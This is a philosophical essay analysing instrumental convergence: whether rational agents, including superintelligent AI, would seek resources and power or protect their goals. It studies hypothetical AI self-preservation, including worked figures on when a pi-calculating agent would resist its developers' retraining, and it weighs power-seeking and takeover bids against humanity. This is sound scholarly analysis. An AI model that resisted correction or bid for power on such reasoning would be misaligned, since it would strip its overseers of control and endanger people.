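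Bostrom describes a very different case, in which an agent's final goals are fairly unbounded, so that it always has a use for more, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Success might let it shape the future of life that began on Earth, so he thinks a rational agent in this position would place a very high value on enhancing its own cognition. The attempt could be rational even if it required large sacrifices, because success would bring so much. But this argument relies on the agent having large ambitions and an unusual opportunity, and Bostrom himself calls it a special case.

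### Are low costs an assumption about desires?

Gallow objects to the claim that costs would be low for a superintelligence. "A cost is something you don't want", he writes, so to assume that Sia's costs are low is to assume something about what she wants. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be sceptical of such assumptions when they are made without empirical evidence. We find earning money tedious and would be glad to get it done in an hour, but we shouldn't assume that an alien intelligence would feel the same way.

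This is true of some drawbacks. An agent might want the asteroid belt left exactly as it is. It would then regard even one probe made of asteroid metal as a disaster, however skilled it became at building them.

But Gallow's reply conflates what an attempt uses up with how much the agent minds. A probe needs metal, energy and time, and better engineering reduces those amounts whatever the engineer wants. To conclude that the attempt is then a small sacrifice for the agent, we need only assume that it would mind spending these resources mainly because it could have used them for its goal. This assumption about desires is fairly weak, and much of the case for goal realisation already depends on it. If resources help with most goals because agents can put them to use, then spending very few of them should be a small sacrifice for most goals. So the reply largely doesn't apply to losses of time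 and opportunity, since almost any agent faces them and skill can reduce the amounts involved.

Time spent acquiring something useful may matter more to one agent than to another. Gallow imagines that Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi and can either continue or take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. He says that we should not assume away the possibility that she would "rather not take time away from her calculations". Whether she would depends on what she wants. Suppose she can calculate a billion digits a day, and a ten-day break to gather hardware would double her speed. If she wants to calculate as many digits as possible in the end, she should take the break if she expects to run for more than 20 days from its start, since that is when she would catch up. If she wants to be calculating at every moment, any break works against that goal, and calculating faster afterward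 does not make up for it.

A faster superintelligence would need a shorter break from calculating, so more of the agents that want as many digits as possible would accept the break. An agent that tolerates no interruption would still refuse. Most people who read "its only goal is to calculate pi" probably imagine the agent that wants digits, which makes the example sound more threatening. The description fits both agents, and the orthogonality thesis allows both.

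Another difficulty, which neither Bostrom nor Gallow discusses, is that an agent that becomes better at acquiring things will usually become better at everything else too, so it gives up more for each hour it spends acquiring them. A surgeon may be able to mow her lawn faster than the boy next door and still be right to pay him to do it. If greater intelligence makes Sia ten times faster at both gathering hardware and calculating, she gives up as many digits to get the hardware as before. The defence works only if intelligence reduces the time an attempt takes by a larger factor than it raises the value of that time.

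The probe meets this requirement because, after the launch, the copies do the work and the superintelligence can go back to its calculations. The same could be true of any investment that an agent can delegate or run in parallel, but it would not be true of an attempt that demanded the agent's full attention, such as a long conflict with people trying to stop it.

When Gallow posted a draft of his paper in 2023, under the title *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter proposed a model in which early investment is clearly worthwhile. An agent acts for a million steps in a world described by 1,000 numbers. An ordinary act can change one number by 0.01. If the agent spends one step improving its technology, each later act can change a number by 0.1. The commenter draws the agent's utility function at random from a very wide range, and expects almost all agents to improve their technology early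 and use the extra control later.

Improving its technology first helps an agent that wants to make a large change. To raise a number by 100, the agent needs 10,000 ordinary steps, but only 1,001 if it improves its technology first. An agent that wanted to raise one number by exactly 0.01 would do better not to improve its technology, at least if the improvement replaced the smaller steps with larger ones. But the model has few such agents because it gives them so much time and so many ways to use it.

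Gallow replied with a theorem about whole plans, and the two disagreed about whether it bears on the choice of a first step. But the commenter's model has a more basic limitation as a defence against the objection from cost. It assumes that improving technology always succeeds, takes one-millionth of the agent's time, and provokes nobody, so *p* is 1 and the cost is almost nothing by stipulation. The commenter says that the real world inspired these assumptions, and they may describe a long-lived agent without rivals reasonably well, but they are a poor fit for Sia's trip to the grocery store.

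### What the agent could do instead

Much of the disagreement about power is about *b*, the agent's prospects if it does not seek power. Tarsney argues that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. Suppose that such power would guarantee the agent's goal (*q* = 1) and that a failed bid would ruin any hope of it (*f* = 0). The threshold for *p*, the chance that the bid succeeds, is then *b*. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting what it wants peacefully should make the bid only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of winning, while an agent with a 5 per cent chance should make it if it is more than 5 per cent sure.

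Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for absolute power, and where pursuing power is usually risky and rules out other things one might want, such as a quiet private life. He thinks the convergence of power as a goal might tell us relatively little about what agents would do in such a world. He also leaves open how likely an agent with unknown goals would be to seek power if, as in the case where Gallow declines to become a billionaire, it had only a limited chance of success and failure would have serious consequences.

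How much power an agent already has also matters. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that a father needs some resources to care for his children, but it does not follow that acquiring more is in his best interests however much he has. Svarc argues that a prediction of human destruction would need a far stronger premise than Bostrom's thesis, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be the AI's *best* chance of achieving what it wants overall, even when this would cause destruction to humanity. The word "best" adds the comparison with *b* that Bostrom's thesis leaves out.

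Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose argument Svarc was criticising, are sympathetic to this point. They reply that the argument can be strengthened by assuming more about the conditions AI systems will face. People might constantly destroy systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour, and frustrate most of their goals. Such a system would have poor prospects if it did nothing, so a risky bid for power would look better by comparison. Cappelen and colleagues also observe that deterrence depends on the two sides being roughly comparable in strength. If humanity could do little to punish a vastly more powerful system for a failed bid, that system would have less to lose by trying.

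Both replies lower the threshold, but they are predictions about how people will treat AI systems and how strong those systems will be, and they don't follow from the usefulness of power. People can also raise the threshold. Suppose, with *q* still at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, that a pi calculator whose owners keep interrupting it has a 30 per cent chance of reaching its target without bidding for power. It should make the bid if it thinks the chance of success is above 14 per cent. If the owners guarantee it enough computing time to raise its chance without a bid to 80 per cent, it should bid only if it is at least 86 per cent confident of success.

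A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubts that such arrangements would work. The commenter guesses that AI systems would value their best harmless alternatives at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and we would fail to commit in advance to sharing with them. Those alternatives could still be worth something despite the small overlap, since people can supply a pi calculator with electricity without caring about pi. But the calculator would have to expect the supply to continue, and a guarantee that its owners could withdraw at any time might not change its estimate of *b* very much.

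## Does the usefulness of a thing give an agent a reason to pursue it?

Gallow has *a* reason to try to become a billionaire, but trying may still be irrational, just as you can have a reason to eat a second slice of cake and a better reason not to. Bostrom's argument starts from reasons that can be outweighed in this way, such as the pi calculator's reason to keep running. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the usefulness of a dangerous amount of resources doesn't reliably give an agent even a reason of this kind to pursue them.

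### From goals to reasons

Sharadin begins with a view of instrumental reasons that he thinks almost everyone holds. If you want to stay dry in the rain and your umbrella works, you have a reason to open it. You have no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes, or if you want to get wet. According to this view, which he calls promotionalism, an agent has an instrumental reason for an act if and only if the act *promotes* one of its goals. He then reconstructs Bostrom's argument like this:

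1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

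The conclusion follows from the premises, and Sharadin accepts promotionalism, so he criticizes the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal.

This claim is about *acting to acquire* resources, whereas goal realisation is about having them. Sharadin is right to put it this way, because a reason for action has to be a reason to do something, and Bostrom concludes that the pi calculator would often have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources". The difference is easy to miss because resources are versatile. An agent with more energy than it could use might sell the surplus and buy something more useful. This shows that the agent should accept the energy if somebody delivered it, but not that it should act to acquire it.

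Some philosophers would object to promotionalism instead. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that adopting a goal creates a reason to take the means to it, since a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by deciding to kill him. If Raz is right, and there is nothing worthwhile about computing pi, the pi calculator may have no reason to get more hardware. But it may get the hardware anyway, just as the murderer may use the poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what an agent has reason to do from what would make its acts and attitudes cohere. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war acts coherently when he presses the button, whether or not he has a reason to press it. Bostrom wants to predict behaviour, so he needs only the claim about coherence.

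### Likelier than what?

Whether acquiring resources promotes a goal depends on what promotion is. On the probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal likelier than some baseline, *B*. With *G* again standing for the goal's coming about and *S* for the attempt, trying to get the resources promotes the goal when

P(*G* | *S*) > *B*.

Choosing *B* has proved surprisingly hard. Mark Schroeder takes it to be the chance that the goal is achieved if the agent does nothing at all, and Stephen Finlay takes it to be the chance if the agent does not perform the act in question. Others use the chance just before the agent acts.

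Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who wants tenure. Artie's chance of getting it is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically, and 0.001 if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so there is a 0.88 chance that he will publish regularly, a 0.10 chance that he will publish sporadically, and a 0.02 chance that he will not publish at all. Before he decides, his chance of tenure is therefore

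0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

Whether publishing sporadically promotes his goal depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Chance of tenure at the baseline | Does publishing sporadically (0.75) promote tenure? |
|---|---|---|
| He does nothing, and so never publishes | 0.001 | Yes |
| He does not publish sporadically | 0.929 | No |
| He has not yet decided | 0.911 | No |

Sharadin thinks it absurd that publishing a few papers should count against Artie's goal merely because he was already likely to publish more. That seems to favour doing nothing as the baseline, but this baseline fails in other cases. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he does something, such as following up on his application. Doing nothing is then the only way for him to promote his goal, but it can't raise his chance of getting the job above the baseline, because it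 is the baseline.

Finlay's baseline has a similar problem. If writing to either the chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair, then writing to the chair does not raise his chances. It still seems to promote his goal, since it guarantees the job. Behrends and DiPaolo object to both Schroeder and Finlay that an act can promote a desire even when the probability of satisfying it is already 1 and cannot rise.

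Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to compare acts with each other instead of with a single baseline. Doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given the first than given the second. For example, publishing sporadically rather than never promotes tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not. When we say only that an act promotes a goal, listeners infer the comparison from context.

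If promotion is comparative, so are the reasons that depend on it. Suppose Brett's alternative to cooking and eating people is cooking and eating poison. Nearly any goal would then give him a reason to choose people over poison. It would be true, relative to that alternative, that he has a reason to cook and eat people almost whatever he wants, but you would need to avoid him only if those were likely to be his options.

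### Extreme, moderate or none

The claim about resources therefore needs a stated alternative too. Trying to get extreme resources *rather than none* very plausibly promotes almost any goal. But this gives an agent a reason to do something dangerous only when it must choose between those two, and Sharadin expects that superintelligent agents would rarely if ever face that choice. He adds that we could keep the choice from arising by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a moderate income.

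If people are safe only when the agent settles for a moderate amount of resources, it is more worrying for the agent to try to get extreme resources *rather than moderate ones*. Here Sharadin thinks the claim about promotion is "simply false". If he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and the million would get in his way if he wanted to belong to the middle class.

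The suggestion about a guaranteed income is weaker than it seems, because an agent with a moderate income must still decide whether to try for more. If trying would serve its goals better than stopping, the income has only changed which choice the agent faces. So Sharadin's case depends on whether most goals are at least as likely to be achieved if the agent settles for a moderate amount as if it tries for more.

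Bostrom's best reply is that having enough resources is rarely as good as having more. Suppose Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. With a moderate amount of equipment she has a 99 per cent chance of completing an accurate count. Otherwise a storm washes some of the sand away, a counting machine fails, or somebody interferes. She could use more resources to build a sea wall, check the machines or guard the beach. If they raised her chance to even 99.1 per cent, the extreme amount would be better than the moderate one. Sharadin's examples avoid this because buying gum *right now* leaves no time to put a million dollars to use, but few of the goals that people worry about have to be achieved so quickly.

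This is a good reply to the claim that a million dollars would be no more useful than one. But it is again about having resources, whereas Sharadin's claim is about trying to get them. He applies the distinction even to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Trying for an extreme amount is harder than trying for a moderate one, and failure can be more devastating. If people would dismantle Sia for trying and failing to take a whole planet's resources, she is in much the same position as the agent that wants 32 paperclips. She is already so likely to complete her count that only a very small risk of failure would be worth taking.

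Bostrom's reply is therefore strongest when the agent loses almost nothing by failing, as when a superintelligence without rivals launches a self-copying probe. In such cases, trying for extreme rather than moderate resources probably promotes a wide range of goals, and the comparative account allows this. But the account shows that Bostrom's argument needs a premise about the agent's alternatives.

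It also matters how common modest goals are. Sharadin acknowledges that a few goals like buying gum can't refute Bostrom's thesis. But he thinks there are many such goals, and that Bostrom has given no reason to expect most superintelligent agents to have open-ended ones. This seems fair, but Sharadin's examples don't show that modest goals would be common among such agents either.

Someone who doubts that promotion is comparative can still accept much of his criticism. If doing nothing is always the right baseline, Artie has a reason to publish sporadically, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that he will. Likewise, an agent might have a reason to seek extreme resources just because that would be better than doing nothing, yet nearly always do something even better instead.

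### Making the world fit the goal

Sharadin also tests an account of promotion based on fit instead of probability. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas someone with a goal tries to make the world fit it. On this account, an act promotes a goal if the world in which the agent performs it fits the goal better than the world did before. Counting each grain therefore promotes Sia's goal, because a beach with 99 per cent of its grains counted fits the goal better than one with 50 per cent counted.

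This account covers goals that nobody could achieve. Suppose an agent's goal is to achieve nothing. Success would itself be an achievement, so the agent's chance of success is always zero and no act can raise it. But the agent could still come closer to this goal by frustrating its others.

Sharadin argues that acquiring extreme resources doesn't improve the fit between the world and most goals. If he wants to buy gum and already has a million dollars, gaining another doesn't bring the world closer to one in which he has bought it. If Sia wants to count sand, she hasn't counted any by acquiring a continent's worth of metal. Resources improve the fit only if the goal itself involves them, and Bostrom cannot assume that almost every goal does.

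This part of his argument is weaker, because it would also rule out many ordinary instrumental reasons. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, use the example of visiting the dentist to avoid future toothache. Your teeth are no healthier in the waiting room than they were at home, so if we judge the fit at that moment, going there has not promoted your goal. If we also count what happens afterwards, it has, but then metal also promotes Sia's goal if she later uses it to build counting machines.

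Sharadin anticipates part of this. He grants that resources could make a complete count more likely, and he notes that defenders of the fit-based account typically combine it with a probabilistic one. He replies that this brings back the problem of the baseline and his argument about extreme and moderate amounts. That reply is reasonable, but it means his case depends almost entirely on the comparative argument.

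### Necessary means and helpful ones

Bostrom might try to avoid theories of promotion by appealing to a more familiar principle, which goes back to Immanuel Kant. Whoever wills an end must, if rational, also will the means *necessary* to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the word "necessary" matters. Suppose you intend to go to Alaska and believe that flying would get you there. You can coherently refuse to fly because you mean to take a cheaper ship. But you would be incoherent if you believed that you would get there only by intending to fly, and still did not intend to fly.

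Even this is not quite strict enough. A new doctoral student who wants the degree will eventually have to submit the final paperwork, but she need not intend to do so now if she trusts that she will when the time comes. The entry reports Raz's view that opportunities to be incoherent in this way may be very rare.

The pi calculator cannot calculate anything without electricity, so if it intends to continue and believes that it must secure a supply now, it would be incoherent not to intend to. But it can continue without a second computer, and certainly without unlimited resources. Most things that increase the chances of a goal, as Bostrom's convergent values do, are not necessary for it. (Even when a means is necessary, an agent could become coherent by giving up the end. Whether a rational agent would give up a final goal is a separate question.)

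The simplest broader principle that might cover merely helpful means is that if you have a reason to do something, and not just as a means to something else, you have a reason to take *every* means to it. Kiesewetter and Gertken object that this gives people too many reasons. They imagine a president with a mild headache who could take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would immediately kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. The missile would end the headache, so this principle implies that he has a reason to launch it. Defenders of such principles usually reply that he does have a reason, but one so heavily outweighed that mentioning it sounds odd. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that the claim still sounds wrong, even after everyone has agreed that the reason may be far too weak to matter.

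They suggest that you may have a reason to take *some* means to your end without having a reason to take each of them. If the pi calculator could speed up its work by improving its algorithm, renting a computer or seizing a data centre, it would have a reason to do one of these, but it might have no reason to seize the data centre in particular, even though that would help. Raz's principle is more generous. If you have an undefeated reason to be in Oxford, you have a reason to take each way of getting there, whether driving, taking the train, taking the bus or begging a lift, but no reason to take more than one. On either view, someone who knows only that seizing the data centre would help cannot tell which means the pi calculator will choose.

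A means can also be superfluous. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve his pain. Adding Drug 2 would cancel Drug 1's effect, but the two would then combine to form a third drug that also relieves the pain. Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however little it costs. Likewise, Sia would seem to have no reason to acquire free resources if she were certain to complete her count without them. Bostrom's defence is that she would never be quite certain, so she might want a sea wall.

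### Some reason and most reason

According to promotionalism, an agent has a reason to do something if doing it would promote even one of its goals, so it is very easy to have some reason. Suppose that trying for extreme resources rather than moderate ones would promote only a tenth of possible goals. If an agent has 20 goals, chosen independently and at random, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them gives it a reason to try. But its other goals may give it reasons not to, and what it should do depends on all its goals together.

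The phrase "more reason" can hide this. Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine that you have promised to help your neighbour Paul with his gardening, and have a weaker reason to help another neighbour, George. But your ex-spouse will be at Paul's, and your being there would cause everyone a lot of trouble. The reasons *in favour of* helping Paul are stronger, since you made a promise, yet you have more reason overall to help George. Similarly, the reasons in favour of acquiring resources might be stronger than those in favour of any other option, and the agent might still have most reason overall to do something else.

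An agent may have little reason to take even a necessary means to its end. The encyclopedia borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but can review it only if he accepts the invitation. If he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, so he may have much less reason to accept than a more reliable colleague would. (Some philosophers insist that he ought to accept *and* write the review.) For the same reason, a pi calculator that needs a rare component may have little reason to try to get one if it would probably never manage to install the component.

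In his main argument, Sharadin sets aside how strong an agent's reasons are, as he thinks Bostrom does. But he suspects that any reasons to acquire extreme resources are extremely weak. He also points out that an agent could have such a reason in every situation and seldom act on it, because it usually has a stronger reason to do something else.

Even if an agent has most reason to acquire resources, how many it should acquire is still an open question. Thorstad observes that most people, himself included, sometimes pursue money, but that far fewer rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Similarly, an agent calculating pi might have most reason to get a second computer and, once it had one, most reason to continue calculating.

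## Must a rational agent try to keep its goals?

Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged, seems the easiest item to defend on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. An agent that aims to calculate pi can do so without a second computer, but it will probably stop calculating if it loses that aim. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to work for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. His argument covers only final goals, since an agent will routinely drop an instrumental goal when it learns of a better means.

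He thinks the motive to keep one's goals is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. If the pi calculator deletes itself after starting an exact copy on another machine, the copy will go on computing digits, but if it keeps running and comes to prefer chess, the computation stops. People tend to rank survival higher, which he attributes to our wanting to survive for its own sake.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Their argument applies even if keeping a goal has no drawbacks and the agent wants nothing else. If they are right, a rational agent could abandon a goal for no gain, even though keeping a goal would help the agent achieve it in nearly every case.

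### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom himself describes four kinds of case in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. The most familiar is social signalling, as when an agent adopts the goal of keeping its word so that others will trade with it. In another, others may have preferences about what the agent wants, and it could change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. In a third, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

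In the remaining case, storing the goal takes up memory the agent could use to pursue it. Suppose part of the pi calculator's goal is a long set of rules for choosing between notations, and the memory they take up could be used to produce 1,000 more digits. If the rules have a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and would then be worth a million digits to the calculator, the expected value of keeping them is only one digit, so it should delete them.

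In all four cases, the agent changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already had. A pi calculator that becomes honest so that it can buy electricity does so in order to calculate pi. These exceptions therefore limit how often an agent should keep its goals, but they don't remove the assumption that it judges any change by its present goals.

Humans fit this picture less neatly. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we do not know exactly what they are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love the child for its own sake, despite not caring much about children when deciding. That person may already want to be a parent, with everything that involves, in which case the change serves a present goal. But Bostrom does not claim that every such case works this way.

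### Before, during and after the change

Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). An ends-rational agent might obviously drop a goal after finding no reason to keep it. Bostrom's thesis is about means-rationality, so they ask whether an agent that is rational only about means may drop a goal too.

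A critic in the online discussion of the paper adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day.

On Monday, Marian has the goal and paints half the wall. That evening she doesn't press the button, and the goal disappears while she sleeps. On Tuesday she goes for a walk instead of painting, and the wall stays half blue.

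*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants a blue wall on Monday but no longer wants one on Tuesday. On Monday she has not yet failed to get it, and by Tuesday, when she takes no steps towards it, it is no longer her goal. Throwing away her brushes on Monday night would be different if she still wanted a blue wall in the morning, because she would have left herself unable to achieve a goal she still had.

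The critic replies that Marian is irrational on Monday evening. She wants the wall to be blue, knows that it will not be unless she presses the button, and decides not to press it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call the "delay objection". They grant that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

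The critic seems to be right that failure is the wrong test for irrationality. If Marian painted the wall with great care and a flood then washed it away, she would fail without having been irrational. If she stayed in bed, convinced that nobody else would paint the wall, and a neighbour happened to paint it blue, she would get what she wanted even though she had been irrational. So the fact that Marian never fails at a current goal does not show that she was rational on Monday.

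A precise statement of the rule about means helps here. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out the philosopher John Broome's version, in which every condition concerns the same time *t*. Rationality requires that an agent intend a means *m* at *t* if, at *t*,

- she intends an end *e*,
- she believes that without *m*, *e* would not come about, and
- she believes that *m* would not come about unless she intended it then.

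On Monday evening, Marian has her last chance to press the button and meets all three conditions for pressing it. She does not intend to press it, so she breaks the rule. This is true even though the wall would not have turned blue until Tuesday, because the rule depends on when she intends the end, not on when the end comes about.

But she could also comply with the rule by giving up the end. Suppose there is no button, and Marian can drop the goal by deciding to. At one moment she wants the wall blue and intends to finish it, and at the next she has neither the want nor the intention. She doesn't break Broome's rule at either moment. The timing argument therefore works for a goal that an agent drops instantly, but not for one that it knowingly allows to lapse later. An AI that lets its developers retrain it next week would be doing the latter, at least if it believed that its goal could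 not be achieved after the retraining.

That condition will often fail, because keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it but isn't necessary. An agent whose goal is to calculate pi, for example, might expect a copy of itself to finish the work. Southan and colleagues could then be right that no rule about necessary means requires the agent to keep its goal, but the reason would be unrelated to timing.

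### Judging the future by the present goal

Bostrom often has in mind an agent that maximises expected utility, and such an agent also compares means that are merely helpful. A commenter imagined two acts that each produce ten paperclips today, but the second also makes the agent want cakes instead of paperclips. Suppose the agent will make ten more paperclips tomorrow if it still wants them. An agent that cares only about today's paperclips has no preference between the acts, while one that cares about all the paperclips it will ever make prefers 20 to ten and so keeps its goal.

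*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reports a strong version of this argument, in which an agent fixated on maximising a utility function would "never choose that action" if it could foresee that the action would alter the function. "Never" is too strong, given Bostrom's exceptions. Another commenter added the case of an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, where killing would not get it more paperclips. The agent can drop the part of its goal about killing without losing anything, because it will go on acting exactly as before.

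Several commenters concluded that the timing problem affects only extremely short-sighted agents. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because the argument concerns what instrumental rationality forbids and not any particular utility function. The disagreement is easier to see if we ask which goal the agent uses to judge later events. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*ₜ be the value that the agent's goals at that time give to a state. Looking ahead from time 0, the agent might maximise the expected value of either

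Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) or Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

An agent that uses the first sum judges every later state by its current goal. If Marian does this on Monday, she counts Tuesday's half-painted wall as a loss. An agent that uses the second sum judges each state by whatever goal it will have by then, so if Marian used this sum, she would not count the wall as a loss.

However, the second sum does not make an agent indifferent to changes in its goals because, as one commenter pointed out, the agent would like to give itself very easy goals. For example, an agent that calculates pi could switch to wanting at least one digit of pi and be perfectly satisfied from then on.

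Southan rejected this description of the argument. Southan held that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, but does not dissatisfy anything either. An agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has that goal.

An agent has no instrumental reason to protect a goal if nothing is lost when the agent stops wanting it. Some human desires are like this. You may want to have ice cream after dinner only if you still feel like it then, so you lose nothing if your appetite goes. Wanting your daughter to recover from an illness is different. If somebody offered you a pill that would stop you from caring, you would see that it would do her no good and would leave her with one fewer person looking after her.

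The orthogonality thesis allows both goals that apply only while the agent still holds them and goals without that condition, so Bostrom's argument needs a premise about which kind agents have. He can fairly say that his examples are of the second kind. An agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible has a goal about paperclips, and somebody would have to add the condition "as long as I still want them". But this is a point about how we describe such goals, and it does not settle how a trained system would come to hold them.

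### Is the dispute about words?

One commenter could not see how the argument was more than a debate over words. The commenter wrote that the AI systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, or the way a pure egoist wants his own pleasure. Such an agent would resist having its goal changed, however philosophers define "goal".

Southan replies that some final goals might lack whatever is special about Gandhi's. Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover superintelligences very unlike us, so we cannot assume that they would care about things the way humans do. Southan also doubts that the egoist should protect his goal merely because he holds it in a different way than an AI holds the goal of destroying buildings.

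Human examples may also mislead us, because people have other reasons to keep their goals. Gandhi might refuse a pill that would make him want to kill because he believes that killing is wrong, whatever he might want later. Ceasing to care about something may also make a person's life worse. Southan notes that an argument about every possible superintelligence cannot rely on either reason, since the thesis does not assume that there are moral facts, and an AI might have no well-being to lose.

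Another commenter objected that a goal without desire behind it is hardly a goal. If you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report, but you don't care whether you finish it, you are not being quite honest. Southan agreed that this point most needed further work and that "timing problem" was not the best name for the argument.

The charge is partly fair. If having a goal includes being disposed to do what one expects will achieve it, an agent with a goal is already disposed to avoid losing it, other things being equal. If a goal is only an end that the agent intends to bring about, as Southan defines it, it is less clear that the agent must have such a disposition. We cannot determine how many capable systems would have this disposition by choosing a definition.

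### What is permitted and what is likely

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler try to refute the view that rational agents tend to keep their goals because doing so helps them succeed. That view concerns what rational agents are *likely* to do, but their argument shows at most that rationality *permits* such an agent to abandon its goals. Rationality does not require you to keep liking coffee, yet you will very probably still like it tomorrow. In the discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational, and said that the argument was not a prediction.

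This makes the argument weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Even if nothing forbids Marian from dropping her goal, she has a reason to keep it and, as far as we know, none to drop it, so we would expect her to press the button. Gallow, who rejects Bostrom's general inference, also finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires.

Whether an agent would resist a change to its goal depends on how large the change is. Suppose developers are about to retrain a pi calculator to play chess. If it accepts the retraining, it has a 2 per cent chance of reaching its target number of digits, because somebody else might calculate them. If it resists successfully, its chance is 90 per cent, and if it resists and fails, 1 per cent. It should resist if it thinks it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, since failing would lower its chance of reaching the target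 by only one percentage point. But if the retraining would only make it stop work on Sundays, and would leave it with an 85 per cent chance of reaching its target, it should resist only if it is more than about 94 per cent sure of success. So the usefulness of keeping a goal gives much stronger grounds for predicting resistance to drastic changes than to slight ones.

These figures assume that the pi calculator judges its retraining by the goal it has now. One commenter argued that developers will probably build systems that do this, because people roughly do it, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't, and current systems already seem to do it a bit. Southan found this plausible, but replied that *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* targets only the argument that relies on instrumental rationality alone. The commenter's argument needs more assumptions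 than Bostrom would like, and it might not apply to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

This is better seen as a defence of a premise that Bostrom left out, though Southan treats it as a separate reason to expect AI systems to keep their goals. An agent that judges the future by its present goal keeps that goal because doing so is useful. If its goals were instead locked into its code, it would keep them whether or not that was useful, and instrumental convergence would not explain why.

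## What if the agent also cares about other things?

A pi calculator whose only goal is to produce digits has no reason to care how it gets its hardware, but people usually have scruples about how they get what they need. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes bend these scruples, but he won't abandon them even for a large gain.

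Thorstad's objection is different from Gallow's. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take years and he would probably fail, so a quick and certain way of getting the money might change his mind. Thorstad's robbery is certain to succeed and might take only an afternoon, but he would lose something else that he wants for its own sake. The inference from usefulness to pursuit needs the premise that none of the agent's other aims outweighs the useful one, and in his example that premise is false.

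Greater intelligence would not remove this obstacle. If Thorstad were cleverer, he would be a better bank robber, but robbing people would be just as unfair. He would also have more ways of making money honestly, so he might be even less tempted.

### How much does the other goal have to matter?

Suppose an agent wants a comfortable retirement and also wants to rob nobody, and we measure the fulfilment of each goal on a scale from 0 to 1. Robbing a bank would raise the fulfilment of the first goal by 0.4 and lower that of the second by 1. Let *w* be the weight that the agent gives to robbing nobody, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to retirement. The robbery then changes the total value, as the agent sees it, by

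0.4(1 − *w*) − *w* = 0.4 − 1.4*w*.

This is positive only if *w* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. An agent that weights the goals equally would lose 0.3 by robbing the bank, so it doesn't. An agent that gives only a tenth of the weight to robbing nobody would gain 0.26, so it robs the bank. It would have left the bank alone if the money had improved its retirement by less than about 0.11, so it does care about not robbing people, but not enough to stop it here.

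A means can also serve most of an agent's goals without being worth taking. Suppose an agent has ten goals, each with a weight of 0.1. Robbing the bank would raise the fulfilment of nine of them by 0.1 each and lower that of the tenth by 1. The agent would gain 0.09 and lose 0.1, so it should not rob the bank.

But having several goals does not by itself keep an agent from harming people. An agent might want to calculate pi, count sand, make paperclips and paint walls blue. Money helps with all four goals, and none of them gives the agent a reason not to rob the bank. Thorstad refrains because some of his goals concern the people he would be robbing.

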